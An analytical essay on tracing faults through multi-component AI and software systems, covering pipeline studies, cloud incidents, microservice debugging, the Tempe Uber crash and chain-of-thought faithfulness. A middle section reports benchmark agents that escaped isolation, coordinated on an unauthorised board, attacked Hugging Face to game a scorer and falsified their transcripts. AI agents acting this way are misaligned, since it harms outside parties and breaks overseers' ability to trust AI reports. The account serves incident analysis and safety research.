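In each of the ten bad bookings, the trace shows that both services were wrong and that correcting either would have fixed the booking, but not that the booking would have been right before the update. The importer needs a record of which version of each service ran, and a way to run the old version on the same documents, to find that out. An engineer who looked only at the first service's test scores would see an improvement and might rule out the update as the cause.

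Wu and colleagues divide the later model's errors into three kinds. Some arise because the earlier model's output lacks information the task needs, as in the importer's example. Others arise because the later model is too simple to use the information it gets, and the rest because it has had too few training examples to learn how.

The researchers tested a system like those that might be found in self-driving cars. One model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and two others used its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the depth model with a different objective reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on their measure. They then retrained the detectors, trying two designs for each, and scored them on average precision, where higher is better.

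| Detector | With the old depth model | With the more accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Car detection probably got worse because most cars in the images were far away, where the new depth model was worse than the old one. That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, since the test included only those within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier images of distant pedestrians were making it harder for the detector to learn what pedestrians look like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model gave better results than the old one with both designs. For Point-RCNN, though, this only brought the score back to 34.2, close to its original value.

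So one update worsened two detectors for different reasons, and the remedy for pedestrians was to change the detector's training data rather than the depth model. A log of depth estimates and detections would not have been enough to work this out. The researchers had to form a hypothesis and test it by retraining the detector.

Wu and colleagues note that developers can sometimes prevent such failures by training the models together, which uses errors in the final result to adjust the earlier models as well. Training a single model end to end already does this, although the model can still perform worse if its tasks conflict. Developers of separate services often can't train them together, for example because a cloud provider owns one of the models. This is a disadvantage of dividing a system, and the benefits of readable messages have to outweigh it.

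### Mismatches between correct systems

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the lack of explicit specifications for learned models. But interaction failures are also common in ordinary cloud software, which is better specified and whose engineers have decades of experience in dividing programs into parts.

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, collected 55 public reports of cloud incidents: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 for which Amazon had published a summary. They found that 11 of the incidents, or 20 per cent, were interaction failures between independent systems. These 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them also disrupted other services.

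This share is only a rough guide. Cloud companies usually publish reports only on their most severe incidents, and the reports often had so little detail that the researchers had to use their judgement. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 12 and 32 per cent. The count also excludes mismatches between components of the same system, and including them would raise the share.

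One incident began when a deregistered monitor reported that Google's User-ID system was using zero resources. The system that sets resource quotas treated zero as the expected load and reduced the quota. The User-ID system then failed, which affected YouTube and Gmail. Each step followed from the message before it, but the zero reflected the monitor's deregistration rather than the User-ID system's actual load.

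Tang and colleagues also studied 120 interaction failures in open-source software, where developers' discussions and code provide more detail. In one simple case, the data-processing system Spark was reading files from the storage system HDFS. HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, but Spark required every file to have a size of at least zero, so it stopped with an error. Both rules are reasonable, and an engineer who checked each system against its own specification would find nothing wrong.

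A contract on the message would have settled which system was at fault, but the answer would have depended on the contract's terms. If it had required sizes of zero or more, HDFS would have broken it by returning −1. If it had defined −1 as the size of a compressed file, Spark would have been at fault for rejecting a valid value. Spark's developers changed their check to accept −1.

### How long engineers take to find the fault

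For *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), Zhou, Peng and colleagues interviewed 16 engineers at 12 companies about software built from *microservices*, small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. The engineers described 22 faults in 13 systems, most of which had about 100 to 200 microservices. They estimated how long they had taken to find and fix each fault, and confirmed the estimates with colleagues and company records. The next table shows the average times for each kind of fault.

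| Where the fault was | Faults | Average time to find and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one service | 7 | 8 hours |
| Between services | 10 | 37 hours |
| In the configuration of the environment | 5 | 40 hours |

Faults between services took more than four times as long as faults within one service. The time also rose with the number of services involved, from about 8 hours for one to 20 for two and 40 for three, then levelled off at 41 for four or more. (Zhou and colleagues give 9.5 hours for one service and 48 for more than three, but these figures do not match the individual times they list.) The engineers chose which faults to describe and may have remembered the difficult ones best, so the averages probably overstate how long a typical fault takes. This would explain the difference between the two kinds of fault only if difficult interaction faults were especially memorable.

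The companies also differed in the records they used. Some engineers read plain logs, while others had tools that collected logs from every service and displayed them in charts. The best equipped had traces, which label each message with the user request that led to it, so an engineer can follow one request through all the services. Faults between services took an average of 45 hours with plain logs, 35 with charts and 20 with traces. The average for traces is based on only two faults, so it is weak evidence of a large benefit.

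Zhou and colleagues therefore recreated all 22 faults in TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system with 41 microservices that they had built for research. Six graduate students who knew the system looked for each fault using plain logs, charts and traces, with a different student using each kind of record. For the ten faults between services, the average time fell from 5.8 hours with plain logs to 4.2 with charts and 3.0 with traces. Traces were the fastest for all ten.

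This is good evidence that recording the path of a request helps engineers find faults between services, although some of the difference may come from the students' skill. But these faults were harder to find than those inside a single service, which took an average of 1.3 hours with plain logs. The students failed to find two of the configuration faults with any of the three kinds of record.

In one example, VIP customers got refunds that were too low because one service failed to pass a login token to others that needed it. A student reading plain logs noticed a low refund rate in the service that handled food orders and suspected a mistake there. A student with traces could see every service involved in the cancellation, including one that supplied a much lower general refund rate, and so came closer to the fault.

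The researchers then gave students a tool for comparing traces. A student picked one successful run and two failed ones, and looked for parts of the traces that were the same in both failures but different in the successful run. For nine of the faults between services, this reduced the average time from 3.2 hours to 2.1.

In one of these cases, as with the extractor's bad note from March, the messages alone did not explain the failure. The first comparison of a failed run with a successful one showed no difference, because the services had sent the same kinds of messages in the same order in both. The fault depended on what one service held in memory, and the student found it only after adding that service's internal state to the trace.

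### The missing comparison with monolithic software

None of these studies asked engineers to diagnose the same faults in a monolithic version of the software, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The closest available evidence comes from engineers' judgement or the history of one company.

Zhou and colleagues asked the engineers which of their faults could also have occurred in a monolithic program, and concluded that only faults inside a single service could. If that is right, dividing a program into services creates the kind of fault that takes longest to find. But the distinction is probably too strict. Several of the faults arose because operations finished in an unexpected order, which can also happen in a single program that does several things at once.

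*Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (2025) is a case study of Carbon Health, an American healthcare company that recorded more than 100 incidents in five years while it transformed its software architecture. Such a record can suggest how the mix of failures changes when engineers break up a system. But a company's product, staff and traffic also change over five years, so a rise or fall in incidents would not show the effect of the new architecture.

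In their talk *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024) argued that microservices make each part smaller and simpler but make the interactions between parts more complex and diverse. On this view, dividing a system makes faults easier to find inside each part but harder to find between parts, so the net effect depends on where the faults are.

Even a good experiment on software would only partly answer the question for AI, because a monolithic model, unlike a monolithic program, has no readable code. If monolithic programs proved easier to debug than microservices, a monolithic model still might not be easier to investigate than a set of AI services.

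### Automated root-cause analysis

Researchers have also tested whether language models can find faults in ordinary software from its logs, measurements and traces. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of records. The best method at its release, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly identified the cause in 11.3 per cent of cases.

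Scores have risen since then. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 34.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's developer reported this score, and it has not been independently verified. An answer gets no credit if any required element is wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, worked with IBM on a similar test involving Kubernetes, a system that manages running services. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on that test, at 47 per cent.

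Some correct identifications of a failure's cause may be lucky guesses. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a newer version of OpenRCA also records the chain of events that led to each failure, and its developers found that a large share of correct identifications were not supported by that chain. An unsupported answer could help an importer with repairs, but it would be poor evidence against the company that supplied the service.

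The test conditions also make the task easier than it would be in a live outage. The method in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) relies on OpenRCA to supply the period in which the failure occurred and the number of root causes. Engineers may have to work out both for themselves. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined OpenRCA and two other families of benchmarks, covering 11 subsystems, and warned that the method with the best combined score may not be the best for an engineer's own subsystem.

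Part of the difficulty is the amount of data, but models also reason badly about it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two sets of cloud failures and identified 16 common kinds of reasoning error, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right.

These results come from software whose services already keep detailed records, so recording messages isn't enough to make attribution easy. The results are weaker evidence about interaction failures, because a model may get no credit for correctly identifying a disagreement between two systems if the answer key lists only one component.

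### Repair without a culprit

Proponents of services can reasonably reply that an engineer doesn't always need to know which service is to blame. If the trace shows that HDFS sent −1 and Spark accepted only zero or more, the engineer can see the mismatch and change either side. When the importer loses money on a delivery date that was "subject to confirmation", the trace shows that the extractor's message left out those words from the document. The importer can add a field for them and specify how the scheduler should handle it. If a single model had ignored the same words, there might be no message in which to see the omission.

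Tang and colleagues' data support this. 115 of the 120 open-source failures led to code changes, and the developers of the calling system made the change in all but one of these cases. They had more reason to act, and changing the system being called might have broken other programs that relied on its existing behaviour. Developers could therefore agree on a repair without agreeing on who was at fault.

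Engineers could also use the interface to decide where to look first. In 68 of the 115 cases, the repair was in a *connector*, a module that handles communication with one particular system, even though connectors make up less than 5 per cent of the code.

The rate of repair is high partly because Tang and colleagues included only issues that developers had already resolved. Many of the repairs were also narrow. In 46 of the 115 cases, developers added a check or better error handling without changing the interaction itself. For example, Spark now accepts a size of −1, but another program that reads from HDFS could still fail on it.

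Finding a lasting repair can take several attempts. Flink, a data-processing system, requested computing resources from another system, YARN, every 500 milliseconds. Its developers had assumed that YARN would respond within that time. When YARN took longer, Flink repeated its outstanding requests and added more, until thousands of requests overloaded YARN. In May 2019 the developers made the interval adjustable. In November they reduced the number of excess requests, and later that month they rewrote the interaction so that Flink no longer depended on a quick response. The record of requests would have revealed the mismatch from the start, but not which change would be enough.

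Explicit interfaces also let engineers look for mismatches before anything fails. Tang and colleagues wrote a simple test that stored data through Spark or a related system, Hive, and read it back through various interfaces of both. It exposed 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many earlier ones. Such tests are rare, and only 6 per cent of Spark's own integration tests involved other systems. The importer could similarly give the scheduler hundreds of messages from the extractor and check the bookings against the original documents.

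The developers of Spark and Hive acknowledged nine of the discrepancies but confirmed only two as bugs. In other cases, they replied that users could avoid the problem by changing the settings. Engineers may therefore be able to fix a visible mismatch without determining which system should have adapted.

### When the components are language models

Two systems can have different rules for the same message whether they run on ordinary code or on language models. AI services usually have looser specifications than Spark or HDFS, so mismatches between them may well be more common, but Tang and colleagues' 20 per cent is not an estimate of how common. Nushi's and Wu's results apply more directly because their components were learned, although both teams' systems are now old. A modern language model would have little trouble with a teddy bear in glasses. But errors that cancel out can still occur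 unless the components are perfectly accurate, and providers often update the models behind their services.

How failures appear depends much more on the kind of code. In 89 of Tang and colleagues' 120 cases, something crashed or stopped, which gave engineers a time and place to start looking. Spark stopped because it enforced a strict rule about file sizes. A language model that received a size of −1 might treat the file as compressed and carry on correctly, or treat it as empty and leave it out of a report. This flexibility would prevent some interaction failures and hide others until a user noticed the wrong result. Strict checks on typed messages can restore some of the early warning that a crash provides.

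Giving each user request its own ID works equally well for AI services, and it would let the importer see every message that led to a booking. Comparing successful and failed traces is harder. Zhou and colleagues' method relies on ordinary programs doing much the same thing each time, which leaves only a few differences to examine. Two successful runs of a language-model agent may differ in almost every sentence and use tools in a different order. The importer could compare the dates and prices in typed fields, but comparing the text would require another model to judge which differences matter.

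Engineers also need more evidence that a repair has worked when a component fails only some of the time. Spark's developers could open a compressed file once and see that the new check accepted it. Suppose instead that a language-model scheduler overlooks the words "subject to confirmation" in 5 per cent of runs, and the importer rewrites its instructions. Even if the rewrite had no effect, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that the next 20 runs all succeeded. The importer would need 59 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A single model with the same failure rate would need just as many runs. Services have an advantage only if the importer can save the extractor's message and rerun the scheduler alone, which takes less computation than repeating the whole task.

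## What incident investigators could establish from records

Engineers can often rerun a faulty pipeline until the cause becomes clear, but investigators of a serious incident may have only the surviving records of a single event. Investigators had unusually detailed records in two cases: an attack by AI agents on another company and a fatal crash involving a self-driving car.

### The attack on Hugging Face

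In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that each recorded one agent's actions and chain of thought. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could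 redact non-public information from their report.

The investigators could nearly always find out who had written a message. They took 100 messages at random and had a language model search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. It found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, and they believe it identified the author of six more. No attribution method comes close to this on benchmarks of failed runs, but finding a message's author is much easier because it doesn't require judging whether the message caused a failure.

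It does require the transcripts, though. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their sources and succeeded with only three. (OpenAI later traced six.) After the investigators warned that they could be missing important events, OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set.

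The messages were also hard to understand without the transcripts. The first one on the main board included "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". According to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, the defect the agent was supposed to exploit produced an output that no other part of the program used, so the agent had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for help. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators had more trouble. They first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

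Using both kinds of record, they reconstructed who did what:

- On the evening of 8 July, the agent with the impossible task started the main board.
- The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget took over its notes and began coordinating others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.
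- Early on 11 July, a third agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others joined the attack within hours. That afternoon, a fourth agent gained deeper access and became one of the main organisers.
- Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

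The second agent sent a few assignments related to the attack but was not one of the main organisers. Someone who looked only for the agent that had sent the most assignments might still have blamed it.

The order of events that happened close together is less certain. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test could not measure errors in the parts of a transcript where the agent seldom saw the time. An importer could avoid having to estimate times by recording the time of every message.

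The evidence about motive came mainly from the chains of thought. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to, or information about, ExploitGym's scorer, the program that would mark their work. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by unintended means, and they hoped to find out how to fool it. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, but the numbers suggest that most agents were not simply following a coordinator's orders.

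Many agents also recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The messages were therefore most useful for establishing what each agent did and in what order. The evidence about motive came from the agents' written reasoning, which a single model can also produce, so it is not an advantage of having separate agents. That evidence is also only as reliable as the reasoning text.

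### False records and unreliable readers

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false records of what the agent had done. When agents gave a reason for wanting to falsify records, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human investigator.

All the cases of falsification METR reports were small, obvious tests, and the investigators found no agent that had used a false record to conceal something important. They argue that if any agent had falsified its transcript on a large scale, they would expect to see some intermediate cases too. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. Their first search for deception missed the falsification entirely, and a later one missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board.

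A small share of false records can affect many attributions, because an investigator who follows a chain of messages relies on the records of every agent in it. If each transcript had an independent 7 per cent chance of containing a false record, a chain of ten agents would include at least one such transcript about half the time. Most of the false entries would be irrelevant to the question, so this figure overstates the harm from the cases the investigators found, but they would still have to check whether any false entry was relevant.

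A second record of the same event makes the first easier to check. In one case, an agent wrote in its chain of thought that its test had worked, which showed that the record of its action was false. The investigators found no evidence that agents had falsified their reasoning. For the importer, a second record could be the haulage company's copy of the booking, which the scheduler cannot alter.

The transcripts also contained far too much text for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. If each had contained only one million, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts and summarise what it found. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had also been copies of GPT-5.6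 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol made several mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

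The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without the model. A model from another developer would have been a more independent reader, although it might have made similar mistakes.

### Many copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model. Investigators who identify the agent that started the board have therefore found a run of that model rather than a distinct component. The copies had different tasks, budgets and experiences, which may explain why some became coordinators. But if training had left a defect in the model, every copy would have had it.

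The sequence of events supports this explanation. Agents were already using an unauthorised board in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July. Two days later, agents started a new one. About five hours after that, the agent with the impossible task started the main board without knowing about the other. If that agent had never run, the others might well have used the earlier board or started another.

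Suppose that nine other agents would have started a board if the first had not. The first agent's degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it, would be 1/10, because nine things would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. The shared model's degree would be 1 if a differently trained model would not have started a board at all.

The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases. This could explain why the agents accepted one another's requests, but it was also outside the agreed scope. The investigators could not replay the incident either, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and they had no access to it.

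Investigators did identify conditions that contributed to the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, so agents assigned those targets had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also launched many agents at once and let some run for days. Engineers could change any of these conditions without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

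Nobody had designed the board or decided which agents could use it, so it was not an interface in Drexler's sense. The agents developed some rules of their own. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, and the first agent complied. In a different case, an agent announced a risky action and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. On 13 July, one agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day they had signed 429 messages, a tiny share of the total. The developers of a designed interface could have required signatures from the start.

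The incident shows that a log of authorised messages may be incomplete, though it doesn't test how well designed interfaces support attribution. Such a log would have shown about 1,200 agents working separately. The main board was also incomplete, because some agents communicated elsewhere as well, though the investigators believe this was a small minority of the traffic. Drexler's argument that a component cannot use information it never received depends on knowing every route by which information could reach it.

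### The Tempe crash

A self-driving car built from separate modules is a better test of designed interfaces. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

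Uber's software worked in stages. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where each one would go and planned a route to avoid it. The next table shows what the software recorded about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
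|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

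The software detected the woman early but did not recognise that she was crossing the road until it was too late. It normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

The system did not report any malfunction. A classification can reasonably change as a car gets closer to an object, and the prediction stage worked as Uber had designed it. The fault was in the rule that connected classification to prediction, and the log made this interaction failure easy to see. Without the log, the investigators would have known that the car failed to brake in time, but not whether it had failed to detect the woman or had mispredicted her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when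 its classification changed.

The log also led investigators to look at how the car handled emergencies. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision. The software determined that hard braking could not prevent this one, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Uber later changed this rule too, so that the car would also brake hard to make a crash less severe.

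The logged speeds give a rough idea of when a correct prediction would have been early enough for the car to stop. Within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, a car travelling at 44.6 miles an hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, when the software predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane. If the software had predicted the woman's path correctly and started braking at once, the car could have stopped in time. A second later, the car was only about 28 metres away, which was too close to stop within those limits.

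The NTSB nevertheless named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The evidence came from a camera pointed at her rather than from the software's classifications. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

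The investigators also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by failing to assess risks adequately, supervise its operators effectively or take enough precautions against their complacency. They attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

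Investigators could not have learned most of this from the software's log. For example, Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing them. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

The two benchmark rules for choosing a decisive step give different answers for this crash. The decisive step would be one of the software's early mistakes under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but the operator's failure to intervene under Chen and colleagues' rule, because Uber had made her responsible for catching such mistakes. The investigators used neither rule, but the probable cause they named matches the second answer.

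The board identifies a probable cause to improve safety, not to assign blame. Under its regulations, it does not investigate to determine anyone's legal rights or liabilities. US law also bars its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages. If the victim's family had sued Uber, the lawyers would have had to establish the facts from other evidence.

As with the Hugging Face attack, the investigators depended on the company under investigation for much of their data, but they could check some of it against Volvo's own modules, which had also recorded the car's motion. The two sets of data agreed. The investigators also went to the site at the same time of night and found that a person could see considerably better than the video suggested. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, so the video alone could easily have led them to conclude that even an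 attentive operator would have had little time to react.

### A car driven by one network

The Tempe crash doesn't show whether the separate modules made the fault easier to find, because the investigators had only one design to examine. A fair comparison would need an equally detailed official investigation of a similar crash by an *end-to-end* car, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions with no hand-over between separately built parts. The Tempe report can still indicate which findings depended on the modular design.

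Most of the investigators' findings about the Uber crash did not depend on explicit interfaces between the car's software components. A car driven by a single end-to-end model could have had the same camera pointed at the operator and the same records of speed and steering. The investigators could also have examined how Uber trained and supervised its operators in the same way, so they could have reached the same probable cause.

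If a single end-to-end network had been driving the car, investigators would have had much more trouble explaining why the software failed to predict the woman's path, because there might have been no classifications to read. Developers can train such a network to report the objects it detects as well as drive the car. But its driving might not depend on those reports, just as a language model's answer might not depend on its chain of thought.

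Replay could partly make up for this. Investigators could rerun the network on the recorded sensor data, with the bicycle removed or the woman moved to a crosswalk, and see whether the car braked earlier. This might reveal which features of the scene misled the network, but there might be no separate rule for engineers to correct. They would probably have to retrain the network and test whether it had become worse at anything else. Uber also had to test its repair, but it could change how the software kept track of objects without retraining the whole system.

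## Locating faults inside a single model

A neural network that drives a car may produce nothing readable between the sensor data and the steering, but most language models can write out their reasoning before answering. Suppose the importer replaces the three services with one model that reads the supplier's document, reasons in writing and books the lorry. If the document gives 3 June and the chain of thought begins "delivery date: 8 June", an engineer can spot the misreading there as easily as in the extractor's message.

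A single model can therefore leave its own record, but that record is as useful as a message log only if a reader can find the wrong step in it and the model's answer depended on the steps it wrote. If the answer didn't depend on them, investigators have to examine the model's internal computation instead.

### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics is convenient for testing whether one language model can find errors in another's reasoning, because people can usually settle whether a step is right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open language models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The model being tested has to name the earliest step that contains an error or report that every step is correct. The researchers chose the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If one step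 gives *x* = 2 where the right value is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer.

Some solutions had a line break after every short phrase, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model divide them all again into logically complete steps before anyone labeled them. Interfaces between services fix such boundaries in advance, but an investigator has to draw them in a chain of thought afterwards, and where they fall affects which step gets blamed.

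The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but many hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts, and dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed. About 30 per cent of the solutions were discarded during annotation. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on 67 per cent for school problems and 48 per cent for the hardest olympiad problems. Experts can evidently disagree about the first error even when they have a reference solution and no agents are involved.

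Readers get an F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how often the reader finds the faulty step in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a correct solution. A reader that accepted everything would score 0. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9. Today's best models would very probably do better. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained readers with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one scored 75.8. The table lists the two percentages separately.

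| Problems | o1-mini, flawed solutions | o1-mini, correct solutions | GPRM-14B, flawed solutions | GPRM-14B, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 88.9 | 97.9 | 62.3 | 93.4 |
| MATH (competition) | 83.5 | 95.1 | 72.2 | 88.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2 | 95.6 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 74.8 | 91.7 | 72.5 | 78.3 |

Both readers were better at accepting correct solutions than at finding errors, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports this as the general pattern. Attribution depends on finding errors, so an F1 score tends to overstate how useful a reader will be to an engineer examining known failures.

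Zhang, Jiao and colleagues showed their reader the steps after the one it was judging, along with its verdicts on earlier steps. In their analysis, a reader without the later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2 per cent of cases and chose the wrong step in 37.6 per cent. With the later steps, it chose the wrong step in 15.7 per cent. They attribute much of this improvement to detours, which are steps that look flawed or exploratory at first but that later reasoning uses and confirms. A reader that can't see the later steps may mistake a detour for the error.

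A chain of thought can also contain mistakes that the model corrects before it acts. If the importer's single model writes "8 June" and corrects it to 3 June two lines later, the mistake does no harm. The extractor sends the scheduler only its final date, so an investigator who finds "8 June" in the message knows the extractor passed on the error.

Good readers also need good training data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the strongest reader in its ProcessBench comparison was trained on a large set of labels for individual steps, while one trained on machine-generated guesses at those labels scored very low. Few companies in the importer's position would have thousands of labelled booking errors.

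### Why the scores are not comparable with agent logs

On flawed solutions, o1-mini identified the exact faulty step 75 to 89 per cent of the time, whereas the TraceElephant investigator did so about 30 per cent of the time with a full trace. This difference does not show that faults are easier to find in one model's reasoning than in messages between agents.

The mathematical solutions averaged between five and nine steps, with many of the errors coming early, while Magentic-One's logs run to 130 steps. A reader can check a mathematical step using only the problem and the lines above it, but checking an agent's web search may require a page that has since changed. Zheng and colleagues also discarded the solutions on which experts could not agree, and a model would probably have mislabeled many of those.

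Testing the same fault-finding model on both kinds of record removes some of these differences. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues ran GPRM on Agent Error Bench, a set of failed runs by agents that did simulated household chores, shopped online or answered GAIA questions. The larger version, trained only on mathematics, found the earliest faulty step in 54 per cent of the runs. It had averaged about 69 per cent on flawed mathematical solutions. It named both the step and the faulty part of the agent in 39 per cent of the agent runs. GPT-4.1, when simply asked to find the step, did so in 28 per cent of them.

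The drop from 69 to 54 per cent is smaller than the gap between o1-mini and the TraceElephant investigator, which suggests that much of that gap came from the readers and the test conditions. The rest could easily reflect GPRM's training, since an agent's shopping task looks very different from a proof.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, notes that models' chains of thought are already often unfaithful. For example, the importer's model might write "delivery date: 8 June" but book the lorry using the invoice date, which is on a different line of the document and also happens to be the 8th. An engineer who corrected how the model reads delivery dates would then see the failure again.

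A model's written steps can be only loosely connected to its final answer. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues checked solutions with correct final answers and found errors in 3.5 per cent of those for school arithmetic, 18.8 per cent for MATH, 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH. Some of these errors may have cancelled out or affected steps the answer did not depend on. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, and the model may have reached others by a route it never wrote down. An error in the text is weak evidence of what caused a failure when half of the successful solutions to comparable problems also contain errors. The same was true of the debates between agents that Pitre and colleagues studied, so faulty-looking steps are a problem for both kinds of record.

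Replay can help settle the matter. An engineer can change "8 June" to "3 June" in the chain of thought, let the model continue from there, and see which day it books. Carlsmith recommends this kind of test, in which researchers change an agent's written reasoning and check whether its behaviour varies in the right way.

The result is harder to interpret than it would be with services, because the single model can still read the supplier's document. If it books 3 June after the edit, it may have followed the edited line, or it may have reread the document, correctly this time. The engineer can tell these explanations apart by inserting a date that isn't in the document, such as 12 June. A booking for 12 June would show that the model acts on what it has written, at least in that run.

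### Shorter and less revealing records

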